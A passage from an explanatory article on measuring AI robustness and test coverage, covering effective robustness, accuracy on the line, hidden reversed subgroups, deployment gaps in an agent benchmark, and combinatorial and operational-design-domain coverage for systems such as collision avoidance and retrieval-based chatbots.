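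The 6 points are also less certain than they look. The line is steep at high accuracies, with expected edge accuracy rising from 67% for a model at 95% to 77% for a model at 97%. An error of one point in System A's routine accuracy therefore moves the expectation by about five points. With System A's two test sets, the margin of error around the 6 points is about 8 points, even if the line is exact, so System A may be ordinary. About half of the variance comes from the routine set, which contributed little to the margin around the raw gap.

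An effective robustness of zero means that a model is typical of the reference models, which may all be bad at edge cases. A positive score can also be misleading. Taori and colleagues point out that a training method could raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both routine and edge cases. They therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a model's edge-case accuracy when the method is applied.

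This happened with models trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. On a test of neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their relative robustness was negative, averaging −8.5 points for those built on ResNet-50. They were less accurate than ordinary models on the difficult frames, but by less than their poor accuracy on the easy frames would predict.

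Most other methods designed to improve robustness helped little on unmodified photographs from new sources. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which gave a small gain. Among models with over 76% accuracy on ImageNet, one trained on 11,000 image categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. A model trained on 300 million of Google's images had −0.23, so more data did not always help.

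### How reliable is the line?

The method depends on the two accuracies following a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested when this happens (a different Miller wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on data from the training distribution and on data from a different distribution. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale similar to log odds. Earlier theory had only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, and a model's accuracy on the new data could fall almost anywhere within those limits.

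In many of the comparisons, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten categories | A fresh collection made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
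| Computer-drawn household objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, for models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, for models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but the gap was predictable from routine accuracy. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or using as little as 1% of the training pictures changed its accuracy but kept it on the same line. Where the pattern holds, a buyer who picks the model with the best routine accuracy will generally also get the best edge accuracy.

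The pattern had clear exceptions. The most worrying is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, where the test images come from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on the new one. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, so it wasn't only due to luck in training. Heavily altering the training images to make them more varied reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. A hospital that chose among those models by their published accuracy could have picked one that did no better than guessing on its own images.

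The linear fit was also weak for CIFAR-10 pictures with a simple kind of random noise added, and for a version of the wildlife data that divided the photographs differently between training and testing. There was no obvious reason to expect beforehand that noise would weaken the fit but fog would not ($R^2$ was 0.990 for fog). Evaluators therefore have to plot the reference models to check whether a line exists.

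Some ways of building an edge set also make a single line a poor fit. ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among the better ones, so they fitted separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. One line through all the models would have made many of them appear to have effective robustness that resulted from how the images were selected.

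### Models with different training data

The measure also depends on the routine set being routine for every model compared. Suppose a model trained at a second hospital scores 85% on System A's routine set, which comes from the first hospital, and 78% on the edge set. The line predicts only 41% edge accuracy at 85% routine accuracy, so the evaluator would credit the model with 37 points of effective robustness. But its routine accuracy may be low just because the first hospital's X-rays differ from those it was trained on.

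The choice of routine test set can change which models appear more robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. They used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set for both groups. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the routine set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was drawn from YFCC.

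Their solution is to use a routine set for each source of training data and predict edge accuracy from all of them together. With two routine accuracies, $r_1$ and $r_2$, the line becomes a plane:

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = w_1 \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} + w_2 \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2} + b$$

To fit the plane, they also trained models on mixtures of the two sources in different proportions, which gave them many combinations of the two accuracies. In a comparison of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, the average error of the prediction fell from 2.22 points with one routine set to 0.95 with two. The ImageNet models' average effective robustness fell from 3.91 points to 0.56, so nearly all of their apparent advantage had come from the choice of routine set.

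The plane works only if the sources resemble each other more than they resemble the edge set. For example, ordinary photographs from two websites are close enough when the edge set consists of sketches. Each added source also increases the number of models needed. For commercial language models with undisclosed training data, the best an evaluator can do may be to use several routine sets of different origin and check whether the models rank the same with each. If the ranking changes, the effective robustness figures mostly reflect the choice of routine set.

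### Groups in which better models do worse

A line through average accuracies can hide a group of cases in which the relationship is reversed. Suppose three models identify animals, and the edge set is half day photographs and half night photographs, with these invented results:

| Routine accuracy | Day photographs | Night photographs | All edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
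| 85% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Edge accuracy rises steadily with routine accuracy, yet the model with the best routine accuracy is the worst choice for someone who photographs animals at night. One possible reason is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. If most training photographs of bobcats were taken in daylight, a model can gain routine accuracy by relying on the daylit background, and then do worse at night.

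Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this is common in standard benchmarks. Accuracy on the line had led many researchers to think that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues claim that the line often results from averaging, and they built OODSelect to find the groups that averaging hides.

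The researchers first trained hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data and recorded which out-of-distribution cases each model got right. They then chose a subset size and gave every case a weight between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusted the weights to make the correlation between routine accuracy and accuracy on the weighted cases as low as possible, with a penalty that kept the total weight near the chosen size. A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together in a straight line, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

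The largest effect was in chest X-rays. The task was to decide whether an image showed anything abnormal. The 1,800 models had trained on four collections, and the out-of-distribution set had 71,433 images from a fifth, which came from a single institution. Across all these images, the correlation with routine accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 (77% of them), a plot in the paper gives −0.60. The appendix gives −0.46 for the same size, with a standard error of 0.14, so the exact figure is uncertain but the sign probably isn't. These are some of the appendix's results for subsets of different sizes:

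| Images in the subset | Chosen by OODSelect | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Other datasets had smaller reversed subsets. The largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of a set of online comments that models had to label as toxic or not, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, and 6% of a set of sketches.

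### Did the search create the result?

A search through 71,433 images for a negative correlation could find one by chance. The better models will have misclassified some images that the worse models happened to get right, and the optimiser would pick those images. Salaudeen and colleagues took several precautions against this.

The most important check was to test the subsets on models that hadn't been used to find or choose them. The search used 60% of the models, another 20% were used to choose among the resulting subsets, and the reported correlations were computed on the remaining 20%. A pattern that arose by chance in the first group shouldn't carry over to the last. A stricter version used different architecture families for the search and the final test, so that a close relative of a search model couldn't appear in the test. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusion was the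 same.

Salaudeen and colleagues also compared OODSelect with the two simpler selections in the table. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, so taking a subset doesn't reverse it by itself. The images that models misclassified most often generally gave correlations near zero. They conclude that the OODSelect subsets aren't just the hardest cases, although some of the hard X-ray subsets reached about −0.4, so difficulty may explain a little of the effect. The balance of healthy and sick patients doesn't explain the result either, because 39% of the selected images had no abnormal finding, compared with 38% of all the images. Rank correlations, which a few extreme models can't dominate, showed similar trends.

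These checks make it very unlikely that the reversal is due to a lucky choice of models. But the researchers tested new models on the same X-rays the optimiser had searched. The result therefore applies to other models trained on the same data, and it is less clear whether it would hold for next year's X-rays from the same hospital.

Doctors could apply the finding to new patients only if the subset were described in terms they could use. Salaudeen and colleagues call their subsets semantically coherent, but the evidence for this is weaker. The share of images with one category of pleural condition (a problem in the lining around the lungs) was 68% in the selected X-rays and 61% overall. The difference is real in a set this large, but far too small for a hospital to identify which patients are at risk. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than they would by chance, which shows that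 the search is stable but not that the cases share anything recognisable. The researchers also had AI models describe the selected images, but they admit the results were inconsistent.

A correlation also doesn't measure how steep the decline is. If accuracy on the subset falls from 80.5% to 80% as routine accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, the correlation can be −0.9 even though the half-point drop would matter to hardly anyone. Someone choosing between models needs the accuracies themselves.

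Correlations also depend on which models are compared. Miller and colleagues found that Camelyon17 was an exception to accuracy on the line, yet Salaudeen and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two of its hospitals, with lower rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.48. A buyer is choosing only among good models, but if a comparison also includes very poor ones, the correlation can be close to 1 even when the good models differ widely.

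Salaudeen and colleagues did not find the reversal in the vision-language models they tested, which had no special training on these tasks. The correlation on the selected subsets was between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the routine and selected images may have been equally unfamiliar to these models, or the training data may have included both. The X-ray result may still not extend to general-purpose models.

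The main objection, which I still find convincing, is that accuracy on the line describes averages, and the average edge case may not resemble a particular user's cases. To address this, an evaluator can choose groups before the test, such as by type of scanner or time of day, and plot the reference models separately for each. These plots show the groups for which picking the model with the best routine accuracy would be a mistake, whereas worst-group accuracy identifies where a single model is weakest.

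### Harder or only unfamiliar?

If all the reference models do badly on the edge set, the line doesn't show why. The cases may be hard for any system, or they may be easy but of a kind these models haven't seen. A developer needs to know which, because more training data of the right kind should fix unfamiliarity but may do little for cases that are hard for any system.

One way to separate them is to train a second model on the unfamiliar kind of case. Suppose System A reads X-rays and trained only at the first hospital, where it scores 96%, and it scores 78% at a second hospital. The developer trains a copy of the same model on an equal number of X-rays from the second hospital and tests it there, on images that it hasn't seen. Two differences are then available:

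- Source drop is the accuracy of the original model at home minus its accuracy at the new hospital. For System A this is the usual coverage gap.
- Target drop is the accuracy of the locally trained model at the new hospital minus the accuracy of the original model there.

The source drop is 18 points whatever the local model scores, but the explanation can be very different.

| Local model's accuracy at the second hospital | Source drop | Target drop | Left over |
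|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| 86% | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 78% | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The last column is source drop minus target drop, or 96% minus the local model's accuracy. It estimates how much harder the second hospital's X-rays are than the first's, even for a model trained on them. In the top row, the two hospitals' X-rays are about equally easy, and System A does badly at the second only because it wasn't trained on X-rays from there. In the bottom row, training on the second hospital's X-rays doesn't improve accuracy, so the developer should look for another cause, such as blurred images or wrong labels.

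The comparison is fair only if both models had similar training. A developer may have 50,000 routine images but only 300 unusual ones. A model trained on the 300 will be weak, so the target drop will be too small or even negative, which would make the unusual cases look harder than they are. The method therefore works better for images from a second hospital than for images of a rare disease. Someone who uses a commercial language model and can't train a copy can't use the method at all.

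### People as a control

A cheaper alternative is to have people answer both sets. If qualified readers score 97% on System A's routine cases and 91% on its edge cases, their gap is 6 points. System A's gap is 18 points, and the extra 12 roughly measure how much accuracy it loses beyond what people lose on the same cases. If people scored the same on both sets, the whole 18 points would need an explanation other than difficulty for people.

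Taori and colleagues relied on this kind of control, mostly using test sets whose labels people had checked thoroughly. They also cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and concluded that an ideal classifier should have no substantial gap between the two. A reanalysis of ImageNetV2 attributed much of the models' drop in accuracy to a bias in how the images were selected. The two findings may be compatible, since ImageNetV2 may contain more ambiguous pictures, which careful people may handle better than the models do. In that case, the gap measures how models handle ambiguity more than how they handle novelty.

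Human performance is a good control only where people and models find similar things difficult. Spelling every word backwards would greatly slow most readers, while GPT-5.4 lost only about 3% on mathematics problems altered in similar ways. Subtracting the human gap from the model's gap on such problems would make the model look extraordinarily robust. People's accuracy also depends on who they are and how long they have. A radiologist and a student would give different baselines for the same X-rays, so an evaluator should report who took the test and under what conditions.

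### A fixed reference design

For engineering work, the control can be an existing solution. The benchmark *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) gave AI agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents could test their work on provided cases, and the researchers scored the finished work on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where they could score both, the work did 18 points better on the provided cases. The researchers call this difference the deployment gap. The hidden cases aren't necessarily rare or extreme, so this isn't a coverage gap, but it raises the same question of what a drop between two sets means.

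The deployment gap depended heavily on how the provided and hidden cases were related. It averaged 10.6 points when both came from the same distribution and 23.8 when they differed by design. When the agents had the answers to the provided cases, it was 20.9. Cole and colleagues warn that harder hidden cases, differences in scoring and random variation between runs can also produce a gap, so a raw gap isn't evidence that an agent fitted its work too closely to the provided cases.

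The researchers checked this on a task in which agents improve a procedure for sizing the concrete frames of buildings. They used the best-known design for each building as a fixed reference. These designs don't depend on what an agent did with the provided buildings, so if their scores also drop on the hidden buildings, that drop must come from the buildings or the scoring. The researchers scored both sets in one batch for six models and subtracted the reference designs' gap from the agents' gap.

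The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187) on the task's reward scale, where 0 is a failed design and 1 is the estimated best achievable. About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. The remaining half, roughly 0.05, may reflect procedures that fitted the provided buildings too closely, but it could easily be chance, since the interval for the whole excess nearly reaches zero.

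The raw gap on the building task averaged only 3.1 points across all fourteen models in the benchmark, but comparison with the reference designs unexpectedly suggested a larger one. If the six models in the check were typical, the reference designs must have scored higher on the hidden buildings than on the provided ones. That would mean the hidden buildings were in some sense easier, and the raw gap understated how much performance the agents lost. A control can therefore increase a measured gap as well as reduce or eliminate it. This is only one of 26 tasks, though, and many kinds of work have no best-known design to compare with.

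Where no reference design exists, other models can serve as a baseline, even without a fitted line. Thirteen of the fourteen models had average deployment gaps between 10 and 22 points. The exception was Gemini 4 Argon, with a gap of 35 points, 18.8 more than the average of the others (95% interval 8.3 to 30.0). Whatever made the hidden cases harder applied to every model, so it can't easily explain Argon's larger gap. Argon ranked fifth on the provided cases and eighth on the hidden ones. The rest of the ranking was quite stable, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of scores.

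A comparison with other models fails when they all get the same score on routine cases, as happened in one of the tasks. The agents had to find features in vibration data that reveal faults in machines, including machines they had no data from. Every solution scored 100% on the provided cases, but the average on the hidden ones was 33%. Because the provided scores were all the same, no line fitted to them could predict which solutions would do better on the hidden cases. An evaluator whose reference models all score near 100% on routine cases needs harder routine cases, or more of them, to measure effective robustness.

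### From one unfamiliar test set to another

Even if the evaluator has done all this properly and System A really is 6 points above expectation on its edge set, it may not do well on other unusual cases. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), 2026), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested whether doing well on one set of unusual cases predicts doing well on others, and found no consistent evidence that it does.

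In a 2025 preprint, Boglioni and colleagues tested models on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "a man is playing an instrument" but not "a man is famous". They trained each model further on examples from one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and seven others. These are the accuracies for two models trained on 128 examples from SNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

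| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the training dataset) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B's gap is 10 points when MNLI is the out-of-distribution set and 46 points when PAWS is. The choice of set also changes which model does better. OPT is 16 points ahead of OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points behind on PAWS, where it is no better than guessing. An accurate report on any one of these sets would have given a poor idea of the results on the others.

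A model that is better overall tends to do better on every set, which alone would make results on different sets agree. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect with the same reasoning as effective robustness. They measured each model at many points during training and fitted a curve that predicts its accuracy on an unfamiliar set from its accuracy on the training dataset. At each point they took the difference between the actual and predicted accuracy, called the residual. They checked whether the residuals on one unfamiliar set rose and fell with those on another. If robustness were a general property, a model that did better than predicted on SciTail at some stage of training should also have done better than predicted on PAWS at that stage.

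Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models didn't have stronger correlations, and changing the training dataset made no consistent difference. The preprint covers OPT and OLMo2, and the published version adds the SmolLM family, with the same conclusion.

The result may not carry over to the latest systems, because these models are small and old by current standards and the preprint's experiments cover one task. Accuracy after training on 128 examples also varies a lot between runs. OPT 30B's 49.7% on PAWS, for instance, has a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs. This much noise in the residuals could hide a moderate general tendency. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the models' original training data included the test sets.

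Even so, the differences between SciTail and PAWS are much larger than this noise. System A's evaluator should claim the 6 points only for the edge set that produced them, and should build a second set with a different kind of unusual case before calling the system robust.

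## How much of the range of conditions the tests reach

A second edge set helps, but it still contains only the conditions that someone thought to include. Suppose System A is a camera that finds runways, and all 200 of its edge cases have a low sun. Its 78% edge accuracy then applies only to low sun, and its accuracy in poor visibility at midday is unknown.

Test coverage measures this limitation. The evaluator divides each condition in the operational design domain (ODD) into bins, such as visibility from 2 to 4 km, and lists the combinations of bins that matter for the system. Then

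$$\text{test coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant combinations with at least one test}}{\text{all relevant combinations}}$$

The camera's conditions are divided into four bins for visibility, five for the sun's height, three for runway width and two for ground cover, which gives $4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 = 120$ combinations. Edge cases with the sun in the lowest bin can cover at most 24 of them, or 20%, however many cases the evaluator collects.

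Each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. Adding three bins for rain would raise it to 360, and then adding four for the season would raise it to 1,440. Twenty conditions with five bins each produce about 95 trillion combinations.

### From a list of conditions to a coverage figure

EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but doesn't specify what level is necessary. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to turn this into a number. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and their method has five steps:

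1. Group similar conditions. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation can become one condition. The evaluator should check that the grouping doesn't hide differences that affect safety, for instance by temporarily splitting the group again.
2. Work out how the remaining conditions depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics and have an exact formula, while others are statistical and need data to estimate.
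3. Remove combinations that are impossible or don't affect safety. An exact formula can rule a combination out. Statistics can only show that it is rare, so removing it on those grounds needs the regulator's agreement.
4. Divide each condition into bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Check each remaining combination for at least one test, create tests for the empty ones, and repeat until coverage is 100%.

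The method needs conditions with a natural order, so unordered categories such as aircraft type require separate treatment.

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots on how to avoid a nearby aircraft by changing their vertical speed. They skipped the grouping step because there were only five variables.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
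|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the two aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers cut this to 192,000 by reducing two variables to a single bin each, because the other aircraft always flew level in their scenarios and because the previous advice describes the system's own history rather than the positions of the aircraft.

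They then removed combinations using two rules. The first is that a near collision must be physically possible in the time left. The aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a vertical distance of 100 feet counts as a near collision. With $t$ seconds left, the largest relative altitude that still matters is therefore

$$h_{\max} = \min(1500,\ 100 + 53.3\,t)$$

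in feet. With ten seconds left this is 633 feet, so an aircraft 1,000 feet above is no longer a threat. From about 26 seconds upwards, the whole range matters. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which is about half of all combinations. Together the rules left 76,416 combinations, a reduction of 60.2%.

The researchers compared these combinations with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%), but only 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained after applying the rules (2.62%). Coverage fell because the rules removed more than two thirds of the combinations in the data. The number of rows was a poor guide to coverage, since each combination covered had about 300 rows on average. The low coverage isn't surprising, because the simulations weren't designed for it. The more useful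 result is a list of 74,415 combinations that still need a test.

I doubt Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety. An aircraft that is below another and descending is safe only if it keeps descending, and a faulty instruction to climb could create the conflict that the system should prevent. An error that occurs only after one of the nine kinds of previous advice could also go unnoticed, because a test with any one of them counts for all nine. The data cover at most about 0.1% of the original 55 million combinations. A coverage figure therefore means little without a list of which combinations the evaluator removed and why.

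### Covering pairs and triples

Full coverage is infeasible for most systems with many conditions. Combinatorial coverage requires only that every pair of condition values, or every triple, appears in at least one test. This takes far fewer tests because each test covers many pairs.

The table applies an example from Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (2013), to the runway camera. The example has four yes-or-no conditions and four tests.

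| Test | Low sun | Snow | Narrow runway | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, for a total of 24. The four tests cover 19 of these (79%). The five missing combinations are low sun with snow, low sun with a narrow runway, low sun with good visibility, snow on a wide runway, and a narrow runway without snow. The tests cover 15 of the 32 possible combinations of three conditions (47%) and 4 of the 16 combinations of all four (25%).

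Two more tests would cover all the missing pairs: low sun and snow on a wide runway in good visibility, and low sun without snow on a narrow runway. An evaluator who had not yet run any tests could cover all 24 pairs with five.

The savings are much larger with more conditions. These are the numbers of items to cover if every condition has five bins:

| Conditions | Full combinations | Triples of values | Pairs of values |
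|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 500 | 150 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 15,000 | 1,125 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 142,500 | 4,750 |

With twenty conditions, 444 well-chosen tests are enough to cover every triple. Lanus and Freeman point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions.

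Evaluators can also measure the coverage of an existing test set. Kuhn and colleagues did this for over 7,000 spacecraft software tests that engineers had written without combinatorial coverage in mind. The tests covered every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables.

The case for testing only pairs or triples of conditions comes from failures in ordinary software. NIST found that one or two parameters triggered most of these failures, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. Kuhn's slides, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing all pairs catches this failure if the bins separate those values. But some of the software failures needed four to six conditions, and testing pairs could miss them.

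It is less clear that this pattern holds for AI. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on deep learning, describes the pattern as an assumption of the method. Programmers write explicit checks on one or two values, but a trained network's output can depend on many features at once.

Some evidence suggests that pairs matter for trained models. Lanus and Freeman describe a model trained to recognise planes in images of Southern California that did worse on images of Northern California, while a model trained on the northern images did not get worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the pairs in the southern images than the southern images covered of the pairs in the northern ones. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), accuracy on altered pictures of handwritten digits was higher when the training data covered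 all the combinations in a test picture. Because both results concern the coverage of training data, they suggest that unfamiliar pairs cause errors, but not that testing every pair would find most errors.

The guarantee also depends on how the evaluator splits up the conditions, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for questions about images. Suppose there are six ways to alter the image and six ways to alter the text, each at three strengths. If the evaluator treats the 18 image versions as one condition and the 18 text versions as another, covering all pairs takes 324 tests. If the kind of alteration and its strength are separate conditions, 36 tests are enough. Both sets have 100% pair coverage, but the smaller one skips most combinations of an image version with a text version.

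### Every region, or the common ones?

Stefani and colleagues count every relevant combination equally, however rare it is. They cite RELAI, a software-testing method that instead samples inputs according to an operational profile, an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

Usage-weighted testing is better than equal testing of each condition for estimating how often a system will be wrong in use. Suppose one condition accounts for 91% of use and nine others for 1% each, and a system is right 96% of the time in the common condition and 78% in each of the others, so its accuracy in use is 94.4%. An evaluator with 100 tests can run ten in each condition or divide them by use, with 91 in the common condition and one in each of the others. Even if the evaluator later weights the results by use, the equal split gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2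 for the split by use.

But a sample drawn in proportion to use can easily miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. This matters most when the rare cases are the reason for having the system. Aircraft seldom come close to colliding, so a sample of ordinary flights would contain hardly any encounters in which a collision-avoidance system has to act. Equal coverage also doesn't depend on a usage profile, which may be wrong, especially for a new product.

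Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that equal coverage can also direct effort to combinations that almost never occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues more broadly that several existing coverage criteria ignore the statistical nature of AI systems.

Many evaluators need to test both routine use and known weaknesses. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test set that should do both. Its prompts come from real users, from experts who write scenarios that users rarely raise, and from synthetic generation to fill the remaining gaps. It seems best to sample routine cases according to how people use the system, and to choose edge cases that cover the range of conditions.

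### One passing test is weak evidence

A combination counts as covered after a single test, even if the system fails that test. A single pass is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, by the exact version of the rule of three. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of the 76,416 VerticalCAS combinations, an evaluator would need about 3,000 tests without a failure in each, or 229 million in total.

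Passing one test in each of the 76,416 combinations is stronger evidence about the average failure rate across them, which would then probably be below 0.004%. That average can still hide dangerous combinations. If the system failed half the time in four of them, it would still pass all four tests one time in sixteen.

Wide bins make the problem worse, because the cases inside them can differ a lot. Merging neighbouring altitude bins in equal groups can also raise coverage but never lower it, so a developer can improve the figure without running another test. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. They also point out that a network may treat two similar inputs very differently, which bins based on operating conditions can't reveal.

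### Conditions that nobody listed

A novel input, such as a runway picture taken through a lens smeared with insects, can fall inside every listed range. If the evaluator has tested all 120 combinations with a clean lens, test coverage is 100%. Adding a lens condition with bins for clean, dusty and smeared would reduce coverage to 33%. A developer who wants a high figure therefore has a reason to leave conditions out.

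Experiments can help decide which recorded conditions belong on the list. Lanus and Freeman describe one method, which is to leave a particular combination of conditions out of the training data, train a new model, and compare its performance on test cases with and without that combination. On satellite pictures of aircraft, image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. The season affected only the share found, and the camera's maximum angle affected neither. This method works only for recorded conditions, so it would not have found the insects.

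Field monitoring can reveal conditions that are missing from the test list. The operator logs the conditions of real cases after release, checks a sample of the answers, and compares the errors with the test results. Suppose a camera system was wrong in 0.5% of tests at midday in good visibility but is wrong in 5% of real approaches under the same listed conditions. An unlisted condition is probably responsible, and a person who looks at the pictures may see what it is.

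The log also shows how much of the system's use falls outside the tested combinations. The standard Good-Turing method estimates how often combinations that are not yet in the log will occur, by dividing the number of combinations that appeared exactly once by the number of logged cases. If 10,000 logged approaches include 150 combinations that appeared only once, about 1.5% of the next approaches should involve a combination that is new to the log.

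Monitoring is slow to reveal rare conditions. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 cases, it takes about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The operator also has to recognise the error, and by then it may have done harm. Monitoring therefore can't replace testing before release, but testers can use its findings to add new conditions and tests.

### When the inputs are free text

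Chatbot inputs have no natural equivalent of altitude bins, so evaluators need a substitute. People can ask about anything in any words, with typing errors, dialect and unstated assumptions, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) concludes that full coverage is impractical.

The simplest way to measure how much of the range the tests reach is a grid of categories that people draw up. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) recommends mapping all categories and variations first and then choosing test cases in each. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) also advises checking test data against logs of real use. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* classifies its prompts by subject, type of task and complexity. A grid is easy to understand, but it includes only the categories its makers thought of.

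Other substitutes use the text of prompts and requests. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) counts a written requirement in a prompt as covered if drawing a language model's attention to it makes a test more predictable to that model. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses features of the wording and meaning of requests to search for varied inputs that cause failures.

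For systems that look up documents before answering, the documents can serve as bins. In *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) divide the documents into short passages, or chunks, and measure the share that the system retrieves for at least one test question. If a collection has 100 chunks and the system retrieves the same three for every question, coverage is 3%, even if all the answers are excellent.

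The tests used hospital records and four sets of financial questions, with three chunks retrieved per question. Running every available question reached only 13% to 38% of the chunks. Choosing questions that retrieved new chunks reached half of that coverage 1.7 times as fast as choosing questions at random. On the hospital records, for example, it took 248 questions instead of 530.

Kim and colleagues also report that faults appeared earlier, with a gain of 10% to 25% on a score for how early a test order reveals them. The gains on the financial questions fell within this range. On the hospital records, two of the five measures fell outside it, one with a gain of under 1% and the other with a loss of 3%. When a stronger model wrote the questions, though, choosing by coverage beat random choice on all five.

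The bigger problem is that they counted two failures as the same fault if the questions retrieved nearly the same chunks. Selecting questions by coverage delays those that retrieve familiar chunks, and failures on those questions are more likely to count as repeats, so part of the gain comes from the counting rule itself. The financial results fit this explanation. The gain was largest where there were four failures per fault and smallest where there were about one and a half.

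The researchers tried similarity thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 for grouping the failures and found almost no difference. But two sets of three retrieved chunks can only have a Jaccard similarity of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so every threshold in that range requires identical sets. A better check would be to have people sort the failures by cause without seeing which chunks the system retrieved.

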